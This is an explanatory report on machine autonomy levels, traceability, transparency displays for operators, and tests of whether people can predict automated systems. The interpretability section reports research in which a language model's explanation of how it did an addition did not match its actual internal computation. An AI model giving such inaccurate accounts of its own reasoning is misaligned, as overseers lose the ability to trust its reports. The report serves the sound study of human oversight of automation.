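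Many diagnostic programs fall between the two versions because they are neural networks, which programmers train on a large set of examples and then freeze. Simmler and Frischknecht's example of level 4 seems to include such a program, since it is based on machine learning. But their question is whether the machine learns from experience, and a frozen network no longer does, which counts against level 4. *Extended Creativity* (2025), a paper on how people and AI systems create things together, uses the same four features and puts a trained network that does not adapt in real time at level 2. Level 2 is the better reading, because a frozen network with no random element gives the same answer to the same scan every time, however opaque it is.

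The rating then holds only for that version of the program. An update from the vendor may change many of the answers, even if the program has learned nothing by itself. A rater should write down the version number and ask who can change the program and how often.

Very different machines can also get the same answer to the question about learning. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) offers a graded alternative that arranges the decisions shaping a system in levels, with the choice of overall design near the top. An adaptation at a given level changes a decision at that level in response to new information, while the decisions above it stay fixed. The system's adaptive range is the set of levels at which it can adapt without a human.

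For the diagnostic program, this means listing what it can revise by itself. One program might change only how much weight it gives to a fever, while another might also change which tests it requests or which diseases it considers. Both get a "yes" for learning, but a physician will find it much easier to keep up with the one that changes only its weights.

### Machines that have no level

Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, and the scale has levels for only five of them. Some of the other 11 describe ordinary machines.

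Suppose a city assigns school places by lottery and publishes the program's code. Any parent can follow how the program draws the names, but running it twice produces different winners. The path is traceable and the output is not determined. Level 3 does not fit, because it requires the path to be untraceable. (If the city also published the random number that started the draw, and the rater counted it as input, the lottery would be determined and would drop to level 1.)

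A price-comparison program can have the opposite combination. It searches whichever shops it finds on the web and picks the one with the lowest total price, following published rules that never change, so the same listings always lead to the same choice. It is traceable and determined, but also open, because nobody has limited where its data come from. Level 3 includes machines linked to an outside variable that was unknown when the programmers wrote the code, so the program is arguably not determined. But it does not fit level 3 either, because its rules are still traceable.

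A rater who must give a number could count the features that raise autonomy and add 1 to the count. The lottery and the price program would then both get a 2, like the opaque diagnostic program. The rater could instead choose the lowest level that includes every feature the machine has. The lottery would then get a 3 and the price program a 5, the same as a connected program that learns. Two raters could therefore agree on every fact about the price program and still rate it three levels apart. It is better to record the four answers and assign a level only when they match one.

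The gaps arise because each level keeps the features of the one below and adds another, which works only if machines acquire the features in that order. Simmler and Frischknecht give a reason for part of the order: once a machine can learn, its input and its path to the output may change, so nobody can completely determine or track it. That is true of most large learning systems, but a thermostat that set each morning's temperature to the average of the last seven mornings would learn from its owner, and the owner could check the result by hand. It is even less clear why a machine with an element of chance must be opaque.

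Other versions of the scale use a different order. Level 3 in *Extended Creativity* covers systems that are deterministic but adaptive, a combination that has no level in the 2020 taxonomy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), on general-purpose AI, has six levels and adds a feature for systems that modify or replicate themselves. Its level 3 covers systems that are indeterministic but transparent, so the school lottery fits there. All the higher levels are also transparent, so a machine that is both opaque and indeterministic has no level. The five features allow 32 combinations, 26 of which have no level.

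"Level 3" on its own could therefore describe three different kinds of machine, so anyone who reports a level should say which scale it comes from. The disagreement also suggests that the order is mostly a convention. Someone could test the order by rating many real machines and counting how many fit a level. If most did, the gaps would be a minor problem.

Simmler and Frischknecht acknowledge that every feature can be present to varying degrees, but they use yes-or-no questions to keep the taxonomy simple and practical. They care less about the exact number of levels than about the idea that autonomy is gradual. This simplification is reasonable for a manager who needs a first overview of 50 systems, but less so when a single system could do serious harm. A program that picks its greeting at random and one that picks a drug at random both count as indetermined, so the rater should add a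 note on how much the output varies and whether the variation matters.

### Traceable to whom

The question about non-transparency is whether "the user and/or observer" can trace the machine's steps. These may be different people, and the answer may differ between them. The developer of the diagnostic program may know every rule, while the physician sees only the result. The patient usually has access to neither the code nor the records of past cases. An auditor may have complete records but no access to the code, because the vendor regards it as a trade secret.

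Police in at least five Swiss cantons acquired a web-based tool that estimates the risk of severe violence between intimate partners. It scores the answer to each of 39 questions from 0 to 5 and combines the scores using at least 50 interacting rules. The rules are fixed in advance, so the tool's makers should be able to trace any result. Officials interviewed in 2019 and early 2020 did not know how the tool weighted the answers or how the rules interacted. The tool's technical autonomy is 1 for the makers and 2 for the officials.

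Most of the officials who worked with this and similar tools nevertheless thought their workings were easy to trace. A rater who only asked for their opinion would have recorded a 1. It is safer for the rater to show the person a past case with its result and ask how the tool got there. Someone who can name the questions but cannot explain why the result was high rather than moderate has not traced it.

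*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* avoids some of the ambiguity by naming the observer. It defines a system as transparent if its supervisor can observe how it determines its outputs from its inputs. This definition works well if the rating is meant to show whether supervision can work. It is less useful to a court, which may care more about whether an expert can reconstruct the decision later.

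Simmler and Frischknecht want to capture how people perceive machines, so they accept that technical autonomy depends partly on the human. A rater who wants to assess the machine itself should answer for the best-informed person who can inspect it, and record the operator's answer separately. A large difference between the two answers means that someone already has knowledge the operator lacks, and a better manual or display might pass some of it on.

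### Inside a neural network

Even the best-informed observer may have no simple answer to how traceable a neural network is. Anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can follow every multiplication between input and output, so in that sense the path is completely traceable. But there may be billions of weights, and a list of multiplications does not explain why the network produced one answer rather than another. People who ask whether a network is traceable usually want to know whether someone can describe its path in terms that a person can check.

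Specialists can now trace how a language model reaches some of its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model from components that are easier to interpret, then mapped how these components influenced one another while the model answered a question. When the model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found components for Texas on the path between "Dallas" and "Austin". To check this, they replaced the Texas components with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

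The check matters because a map of a network can look convincing and still be wrong. If changing a component changes the answer as the map predicts, the component probably does what the researchers think it does. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the map covered only part of the computation. These results don't support a clear yes or no to the taxonomy's question about tracing.

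Such work may do little for an operator, partly because it is slow. Anthropic said in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the map for a prompt of only tens of words. A physician with a patient waiting has no time to have each suggestion traced, and most hospitals that buy a program do not get the access to its internals that tracing requires. A trace also explains an answer only after the network has given it.

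The operator cannot solve this problem by asking the model how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. The model got the sum right, but when asked for its method, it instead described the one children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

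Inspection can still help operators indirectly. If specialists discovered that a diagnostic network was reacting to a label printed on scans from one hospital, they could fix the network or warn physicians about those scans. Either would help the physicians, even if they never saw the trace. Successfully tracing a network should raise the rating for specialists, but the rating for operators should stay the same until the operators' training or display changes.

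### Control and accountability

Simmler and Frischknecht draw different conclusions from the two scales. As the level of automation rises, people have less control over what the machine does, so the organisation needs stronger precautions and may otherwise become liable for harm. As technical autonomy rises, the machine's actions become harder to trace. The organisation must then monitor the machine more and make it more comprehensible, so that the people involved can still explain what it did. A traceable machine makes it easier to reconstruct an error and decide who was responsible.

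They also suggest that later work could turn the ratings into three classes of implementation. Low automation or low autonomy would call for less monitoring and fewer precautions, and high values on both would call for more. The "or" is a weakness because, if read literally, it would put the 777's autothrottle in the lower-precaution class for following fixed rules, even though it controls an airliner's thrust. A high value on either scale should be enough to trigger that scale's precautions.

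No rating can show whether a machine should have the task. Simmler and Frischknecht say people must judge this separately for each function. For example, a calculator and a fixed program that ranks prisoners for early release could have the same ratings for automation and traceability.

They present the levels' effects on legal responsibility, punishment, trust and decision-making as questions for research. The evidence so far is mixed. One experiment they cite to argue that control affects responsibility found no such effect when a machine replaced a human partner. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had people share a decision with either another person or a machine in a version of the dictator game, in which players decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty people felt,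 and only a small, statistically insignificant difference to what they chose. However, the experiment did not vary how autonomous the machine was.

A survey of 799 students at a Swiss university came closer to testing the two scales. The students read about four incidents, including a train derailment and a hospital's failure to triage a patient correctly, and marked who was criminally responsible. The descriptions varied in how much the machine did and whether it could learn. The share of students who blamed the person using the machine fell from 80.5% when it only assisted to 26.8% when it was in control. Blame moved largely to the organisation that had introduced the machine and to the software company.

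Making the machine able to learn had much less effect. It reduced the share of students who blamed the programmer from 23% to 14.4%, perhaps because they thought a programmer had less control over a machine that kept learning. The share who blamed nobody rose only from 10.1% to 12.2%. The students were not judges, and the survey included learning only in machines that were already in control. It did not test opacity, chance or openness separately, so it does not support the order of the five levels of technical autonomy.

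## Deciding how much to show the operator

Engineers may be able to trace every step a machine takes, but its operator sees only what they put on the display. If they show too little, the operator has to guess or remember the rest, as the pilot of flight 214 had to remember what HOLD meant. With too much on the display, the operator may miss the item that matters or run out of time to read it. Researchers have proposed scales for how much a display shows and tested displays on students, pilots and nuclear plant crews. Most of these experiments measure how well people use a machine's advice, so whether people can predict the machine has to be tested separately.

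### Scales for transparency

The best-known scale is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes SAT's three levels. Level 1 shows the operator the machine's goals and intentions, Level 2 adds the reasons for its advice, and Level 3 adds the results it projects if the operator follows that advice.

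For example, a car's navigation system at Level 1 shows the destination and the proposed route. At Level 2, it also shows that it chose the ring road because of an accident on the main road. At Level 3, it adds the expected arrival time on each route, perhaps with a margin of error.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends SAT to transparency in both directions, on the view that human and machine teammates each need information about the other. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies also sorted the functions of a transparent system by level of situation awareness. The committee expected the need for transparency displays to grow, because AI systems change over time and operators with limited training will have gaps in their understanding of these systems.

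Endsley's human-autonomy system oversight model (2017) is broader than SAT. It sets out what affects a person's ability to oversee a largely autonomous system and step in when necessary. Transparency and the level of automation are separate design choices in this model, and both affect the operator's situation awareness. The model has no numbered levels of transparency, so a rater cannot use it to score a display, but a designer can use it to check whether a change in the level of automation also calls for a change in the display.

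P7001, a standard that the engineering body IEEE began to draft in 2016, instead sets testable levels of transparency for each audience. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) lists the audiences as users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the public. Only the levels for users are mainly about an operator's display. An accident investigator is more likely to need records for tracing what the machine did.

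Readers of a specification should also check what its author means by "transparent". Skraaning and colleagues point out that in fields such as remote control and computer networks, a technology is called transparent when it works so smoothly that its user does not notice it. They call this "seeing-through" transparency, as opposed to the "seeing-into" transparency of SAT. A supplier could therefore call a system transparent even if it shows its operator nothing.

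### Criticism of the models

Skraaning and Jamieson belong to a research group that has been sceptical of SAT. Another member, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, reviewed transparency models with Jamieson in 2020. Skraaning and colleagues consider SAT's conceptual foundations weak and its content ambiguous. They found that designers assigned the same kind of information to different SAT levels, sometimes within a single display, and that even displays from the laboratory where SAT originated were inconsistent.

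Two experiments from the same research group, with nearly identical tasks, assign the same information to different levels. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count the working behind a machine's scores as Level 2 information. The earlier paper, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), treats a display of the final scores as roughly Level 2, and the working is part of what raises it to Level 3. Both choices are reasonable, but a designer who reads only that "Level 3 helped" does not know what to put on the screen.

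The ambiguity also makes SAT hard to test. If an experiment finds no benefit at Level 3, the model may be wrong, or the display may not have followed it properly. According to Skraaning and colleagues, by 2020 more transparency had improved performance in some experiments, but not consistently in line with SAT's levels. They reported that effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and that few of the workload results matched the model's predictions. They also wanted more experiments to include a baseline without transparency information.

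These are good reasons not to treat SAT as a validated theory. It is still a useful checklist of what a designer might show, as long as the designer or rater records the display's content and not just its level.

### A low and a high display

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft built two displays for a task in which people send an uninhabited vehicle on a mission. The participant chooses between two vehicles by weighing how soon each would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The weights differ between missions. Hazards such as rain can change a vehicle's figures only if they lie on its path. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

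Suppose arrival time counts for 80% of the choice. An aerial vehicle would take 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 30, but a storm on the aerial vehicle's path adds 14 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. The Recommender doesn't account for the storm, so it recommends the aerial vehicle.

With either display, the participant can see the storm on the map. The low display adds a table in which the row for arrival time is the tallest, because the Recommender gave it the most weight. The participant can tell from the table that the Recommender weighted the factors correctly, but not that it failed to account for the storm.

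The high display also labels the aerial vehicle "better" on arrival time and draws its time as a 20-minute bar with no storm symbol above it. A participant who compares the bar with the map can see that the Recommender left out the storm. If the Recommender had included the storm but added 4 minutes instead of 14, the symbol would appear with the wrong number.

| What the operator can see | Low display | High display |
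|---|---|---|
| How much weight the Recommender gave each criterion | Yes | Yes |
| Which vehicle it rated better on each criterion | No | Yes |
| Which hazards it took into account | No | Yes |
| How much each hazard changed its figures | No | Yes |
| Its final figure for each vehicle | No | Yes |

In the experiment, 131 students completed 100 missions with each display. They had up to 25 seconds per mission and learned afterwards whether they and the Recommender had been right. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and the students knew that it was "only reasonably reliable". In 10% of the missions where its advice was correct, it made a mistake that did not affect its choice, so students could not safely reject the advice whenever they spotted an error.

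| Measure | Low display | High display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in the correct rejection rate. For every 100 missions, the high display led students to accept about four more of the 75 correct recommendations. But they still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones, the same as with the low display, even though the high display made every error visible.

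These rates mean the students made about 83% of decisions correctly with the low display and 87% with the high one. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they had also averaged about 83%. The comparison is rough because the practice missions were few and came first, but it suggests that advice with the low display hardly improved the students' accuracy.

The high display may have helped students confirm good advice, or it may have made all advice look more convincing. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found signs of both, since the students got better overall at telling right advice from wrong but also became more inclined to agree. These results are encouraging for a designer whose main worry is that operators will reject good advice, but much less helpful if a single piece of wrong advice could cause a disaster.

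### Showing how confident the machine is

A designer could also show how likely the advice is to be right. On every mission, 67 of the 131 students saw a label that described the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance that the advice was right, and the labels were accurate. These students were no more accurate and no faster than the 64 who had no labels, and they rated workload, trust and usability no differently.

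The students paid attention to the confidence labels. When advice from the Recommender was labelled "highly confident", they accepted 91% of the correct advice, rejected 64% of the wrong advice, and took 10.3 seconds to decide. When it was labelled "somewhat confident", the figures were 87%, 74% and 12.0 seconds. The labels changed how readily students agreed but did not make them better at spotting errors. Both labels were equally common, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

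An experiment on pilots by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had a better outcome. The pilots used a decision aid for in-flight icing, and those who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. Some pilots reported doing this, although it meant rejecting low-confidence advice that was correct.

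Rejecting all the "somewhat confident" advice would have made the students less accurate, because even that advice was right more often than not. A designer considering a confidence label should first work out how often the least confident advice is wrong. If it is usually right, operators can use the label only to decide when to check more carefully, and they need the time and information to do so.

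### When more information does not help

Several other experiments use the same kind of task. In one by Mercado and colleagues (2016), people used the machine's advice more accurately when it was more transparent, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. They also trusted the machine more, although Skraaning and colleagues note that this held only in particular blocks of the experiment. By contrast, participants in a study by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) became more inclined to accept the machine's advice as transparency increased, rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

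One possible reason is that people check a machine's advice less when it shows them more information. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants could check advice with a calculator but lost money each time they did. More transparency made them use the calculator less but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saves effort, but it would be a drawback if the operator's main job were to check the machine. Participants checked more, and rejected more wrong advice, when more money depended on the decision.

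Gegoff and colleagues examined whether transparency matters more for an unreliable machine. They had 193 people each complete 120 missions with a Recommender that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. Participants saw either a medium display, which showed the final figures for each vehicle, or a high display, which also showed how hazards had changed those figures. To score a hit, a participant had to accept correct advice and correctly judge whether the information behind it was accurate. Participants with the high display had a hit rate of 94%, compared with 88% for those with the medium display. They also made correct decisions faster (13.5 seconds versus 18.0) and had a lower workload (53.0 versus 57.6 on a scale of 100).

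With the medium display, people had a lower hit rate when the Recommender was less reliable, but its reliability made no significant difference with the high display. The high display apparently let them judge each recommendation on its merits, even if the Recommender had often been wrong.

The high display did not keep people from trusting the more reliable Recommender too much. Their correct rejection rate was 76% with the less reliable Recommender but only 65% with the more reliable one. People using the medium display with the more reliable Recommender had a rate of 67%, so the extra information in the high display did not help people catch rare errors. It is less certain that the high display made people more complacent, because Gegoff and colleagues found no significant interaction between display and reliability for correct rejections.

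People also differ in how much information they can handle. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared no, medium and high transparency. More transparency improved accuracy only for participants with a high capacity to control their attention. A designer who reports only the group average could therefore miss that a display doesn't help some operators.

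One option is to let operators choose how much they see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants used a display fixed at low transparency, one fixed at high transparency, and one whose level they could choose. When they had the choice, they picked high transparency on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but no more often when the stakes were higher. Having the choice did not make them more accurate.

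The fixed high display did not make the students more accurate either, although it sped up their decisions. The first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* thus failed to repeat the group's earlier result, even though its 73 students gave it a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size found before. When the group pooled all its experiments with this task, the high display still did better on accuracy, time, workload and trust. The benefit is probably real for this task, but designers can't count on seeing it in every group of users.

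### Trained operators

Trained operators know their systems far better than students do, and they use their displays while doing more demanding work. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In two of them, crews appeared to perform better when displays showed the activity of automation in individual components, such as controllers, protections and the interlocks that prevent unsafe actions.

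In the third study, the automation took control of the plant and carried out the steps of operating procedures, which the crew followed on separate displays dedicated to the automation. The benefit did not appear, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the transparency principle to this kind of automation. But the machine's job and the form of the display both changed, so it is unclear which made the difference. A controller whose status appears beside the valve it operates may be easier to understand than a whole procedure on another screen.

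Some of the least favourable results come from Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report dated November 2025. Twenty-four Army aviators carried out several simulated flight tasks at once. A program estimated their workload and could hand a task over to automation when it was too high. The researchers varied whether the display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and whether each handover needed the aviator's agreement.

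The transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at handling several tasks at once and monitoring the system. It even lowered their understanding of the situation and their ability to anticipate what would happen next. Trust depended mainly on the handovers and was higher when they were voluntary. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers and an opaque display as the default, with more information shown only in selected phases of flight or on demand.

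The sample was small, and these results concern one display. The aviators also had to read that display while doing several other things, whereas the students choosing vehicles usually had just one task. The number of tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2023 Tatasciore and others gave people a concurrent task and still found that transparency improved accuracy without adding to workload. The form of the information probably matters too. Gegoff and colleagues suggest their participants worked faster with more information because it came as symbols and bar graphs, while many earlier displays used text.

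Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that other studies with experts, in automated driving, soldiers' manoeuvres and ship navigation, generally support transparency. But they warn against applying it carelessly when decisions are urgent. In their example, a ship's navigator with minutes to avoid a collision may benefit from a full explanation, but one with only seconds probably needs just the other ship's expected path.

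### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of this research reach different conclusions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe several experiments in which transparency improved decisions. In some, people both accepted more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) conducted a meta-analysis. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft nevertheless cite both reviews as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

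Rajabiyazdi is more cautious. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she combined ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average across comparable studies. Transparency may still have an effect, because with only ten studies the average can remain uncertain even if several of them show a clear benefit.

The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. Transparency "can" improve performance if it does so in some experiments, but to improve performance on average it has to do so across many kinds of machine and display. A designer with a new system is closer to Rajabiyazdi's question, the one about the average, because nobody knows in advance whether the new display will be one that helps.

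A reviewer's choice of outcome also affects whether transparency appears to help. The experiment with 131 students would count as a success for transparency by its hit rate but a failure by its correct rejection rate. An average that mixes such measures could be near zero even if people reliably benefited in one respect.

The studies also use the word "transparency" for very different displays, including a bar graph of a program's arithmetic, a light on a valve controller, and a panel that explains why an autopilot wants to take over. Tatasciore and her co-authors pooled their own experiments, which used similar displays and a single task, so a clear average was easier to find. We can infer little from that average about a cockpit or a control room.

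### Does the right amount depend on the level of automation?

It seems natural to show operators more as the machine does more. An operator already has to study the situation to choose from a list of options, but when the machine chooses and acts by itself, the operator may have no other reason to look.

The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments gives some support to this idea. With a higher degree of automation, routine performance tended to be better (average rank correlation 0.51), but situation awareness tended to be worse (−0.29), as did performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

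The risk seemed to rise sharply when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure comes from at most six experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about relying on student volunteers also apply.

The researchers also looked at whether clearer displays reduced the trade-off between routine performance and readiness to take over. They found no such pattern, but had too few experiments to rule it out. The failures they studied were complete breakdowns, in which the operator knows that the machine has stopped and must remember how to do its job. In the vehicle task, the Recommender kept giving advice that looked normal, and the participant had to notice that it was wrong. A display that helps with one of these problems may not help with the other.

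To find out whether the right amount of information depends on the level of automation, researchers need to vary both in the same experiment. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) comes closest, using the vehicle task again. Participants received no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount, and each completed missions both with and without a recommendation. Adding the recommendation moves the machine from analysing information to choosing an action.

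Participants decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation, but were worse at judging whether the system's information was accurate. Extra information sped up decisions and reduced workload. However, it significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it, even though people appeared to scrutinise the information more carefully when they had to choose alone. In this task, the value of extra information depended on how much the machine did, so a designer could not have set the amount of information and the level of automation separately.

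Vogl and colleagues also varied transparency and authority together, since aviators have less say in a forced handover than in a voluntary one. The two factors interacted. Aviators had the best situation awareness with the opaque display and voluntary handovers, and the worst results overall with the transparent display and forced handovers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if operators always needed to see more as they lost authority. The nuclear studies likewise found no benefit from transparency when automation took over whole procedures, although they did not separate the effects of automation and display. Gegoff and colleagues varied reliability, which is separate from level of automation because a machine can be reliable whether it advises or acts.

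At the highest levels of automation, it may be best to show the operator nothing. Skraaning and colleagues see little reason, for example, to show drivers the workings of electronic stability control, which corrects a car's loss of grip without their involvement. Boeing took the same approach with the 737 MAX's MCAS software, assuming it was fail-safe. But in two fatal crashes, faulty sensor readings made MCAS push the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought against it.

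Both systems act by themselves, so the level of automation does not explain why only one could stay hidden. The more important factors are whether a person will ever have to step in and how much time that person will have. No experiment so far supports a rule that matches each level of automation with a level of transparency.

### Adjusting the display to estimated trust

If the right amount of information varies from moment to moment, a program could adjust it. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) designed an algorithm that shows people more information when they seem too ready to follow a machine.

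They tested it in an online game. The player searches 15 buildings, some of which contain gunmen, and chooses light or heavy armour for each. Light armour takes 3 seconds, but the player loses another 20 if gunmen are present. Heavy armour always takes 7 seconds. A robot inspects each building first and recommends light or heavy armour, and it is right 70% of the time. The low display shows what the robot found and its recommendation. The medium display adds a bar showing the level of danger, and the high display includes all of this plus seven thermal images that players can judge for themselves.

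Gunmen are present in half of the buildings, so when the robot reports none it is wrong 30% of the time. A player who follows its advice to wear light armour takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for heavy armour. Without more information, the player would do better to ignore the robot whenever it recommends light armour.

The algorithm treats trust and workload as hidden states that are each either high or low. It works in four steps:

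1. Record whether the player followed the last recommendation and how long the decision took.
2. Update the probabilities that trust and workload are high. Agreement points to high trust, and a response in under about 1.2 seconds points to low workload.
3. Take into account what the robot is about to recommend and whether it was right last time.
4. Choose the display with the best expected result, including its effect on later decisions.

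"Best" depends on a weight, ζ, that the designer sets between 0 and 1:

total reward = ζ × (reward for good decisions) + (1 − ζ) × (reward for quick responses)

Both rewards are penalties in seconds. Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 196 players who had used the fixed displays. With ζ at 0.50, the algorithm never chose the high display, because the images took too long to study. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it chose the high display when the player very probably had high trust.

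The researchers then tried the algorithm on two further groups, with 100 and 97 players after exclusions. Players made the best decisions with the fixed high display and the worst with the fixed low display, but they responded more slowly with the high display. All three versions of the algorithm fell between these two displays on both speed and decision quality. With ζ at 0.91, players made better decisions than with the fixed medium display but took longer. The algorithm therefore gives a designer finer control over the trade-off between speed and accuracy but does not remove it.

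Akash and colleagues also use "trust" to mean something very close to reliance. In their model, a player with high trust agrees with the robot 98% of the time and one with low trust disagrees more than 99% of the time, so the estimate of trust largely reflects whether the player last agreed. The algorithm could mistake a player who agreed after studying the images for one who agreed blindly.

A display that changes by itself may also be harder to use. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover the effect of sudden changes, because they built it from players with fixed displays. In a cockpit, an operator who was used to seeing the machine's reasons might assume nothing was wrong when the display stopped showing them. The display would in effect have modes that the operator had to keep track of.

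### Choosing the content

A designer can start with the errors the operator is supposed to catch and ask what would reveal each one. For the Recommender, the answer was the list of hazards it had taken into account. For the 777's autothrottle, it would have been a message that the engines would stay at idle as the speed fell. Such a message is short and concerns what happens next, so it could help even a pilot with no time to study the system's logic.

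The operator also needs independent information to compare with what the machine shows. Students could spot a missing storm because the map showed the storm independently of the Recommender. A physician who sees only a diagnostic program's reasons, without the scan or the test results, can check whether the reasons are consistent with each other but not whether they are true. In that case, extra reasons may do little except make the advice more persuasive.

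Information the operator rarely needs can go on a second screen, as long as the design doesn't depend on the operator opening it at the right moment. Participants who could choose their display did not ask for more information when the stakes were higher. An item that would reveal a serious error belongs on the main display, even if other items have to move.

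## Testing whether people can predict the machine

A rater can know how traceable a machine is and what its display shows without knowing whether its operators can predict it. Even a machine as simple as the robot vacuum cleaner can be almost impossible to predict. The only reliable way to find out is to have people make predictions and compare them with what the machine does.

The result holds only for people like those who took the test. In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) similarly treat the intelligibility of explanations as dependent on the particular person and machine, and they judge it from how the two respond to each other. By their rules, a program's reasons for ruling out Covid are intelligible to a radiologist who refutes them. But that radiologist might still be unable to predict the program's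 next diagnosis, so prediction needs its own test.

### Three ways to ask for a prediction

In *forward simulation*, a person predicts what the machine will output for a new input. For example, a bank could test whether its loan officers can predict a program that approves or refuses applications:

1. The officer studies past applications with the program's decisions, along with any explanations that officers will have in the job.
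2. The officer gets new applications without the decisions and predicts what the program will do with each.
3. The tester compares the predictions with the program's actual decisions, including the decisions that were wrong.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines forward simulation as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. An explanation for that same input can reveal the answer, for example by listing a 92% chance of approval. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining only the cases people studied before making predictions.

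In *counterfactual simulation*, a person predicts how the output changes when the input does:

1. The officer sees an application, the program's decision and, in one part of the test, an explanation.
2. The tester changes something in the application, such as the applicant's income.
3. The officer predicts the decision on the changed application.
4. The tester runs the program on it and compares.

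*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a variant in which the person makes the change and tries to get a different output. This is closer to what an officer does when advising a rejected applicant, but Hase and Bansal preferred to ask for predictions because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers.

Both tests suit machines that handle one case at a time. For a machine that runs continuously, such as an autopilot, the tester can freeze a simulation and ask what comes next. The best-known method of this kind is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique:

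1. The operator works through a realistic scenario in a simulator.
2. The tester stops it at a moment the operator could not foresee and blanks the displays.
3. The operator answers questions about the current situation and what will happen next.
4. The tester checks the answers against the simulator's records and, for predictions, against what the machine does when the scenario continues.

For the 777's autothrottle, the tester could stop the simulation just after the autothrottle switches to HOLD and ask what the engines will do if the airplane gets too slow. A pilot who says the engines will add thrust gets the question wrong, even after naming the mode correctly. Because the displays are blank, the method also tests memory, so a tester who wants to know how much the displays help should leave them on at some stops. Each question also gives the operator a hint about what to watch, so it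 works properly only once per person.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose the loan program approves 80% of applications. An officer who always guesses "approve" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything else about the program. If another officer scores 86%, the tester should ask how much of the remaining 20 points that officer gained:

gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30

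The officer achieved 30% of the possible gain. An officer who scores 76% has a gain of −20% and would have scored higher by guessing "approve" every time.

Even a positive gain may be luck if the test is short. On 50 randomly chosen applications, 86% is 43 correct predictions. Someone who always guessed "approve" would get at least 43 right in about one test in five.

The same gain can also hide very different abilities. Here are two officers who each predicted 100 decisions:

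| | Approvals predicted, of 80 | Refusals predicted, of 20 | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 80 | 6 | 86% | 30% |
| Officer B | 68 | 18 | 86% | 30% |

If the bank needs officers to warn applicants who are likely to be refused, Officer B is much more useful. The tester should therefore report accuracy separately for each output.

An officer could also ignore the program and judge whether each applicant deserves a loan. If the program is right 90% of the time, an officer who judges loans well would score about 90% without knowing how the program works. Hase and Bansal prevented this by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind, so that neither guessing the truth nor always guessing one output would score above 50%. In their counterfactual test, half of the changes left the output the same, so always guessing "no change" would also score 50%.

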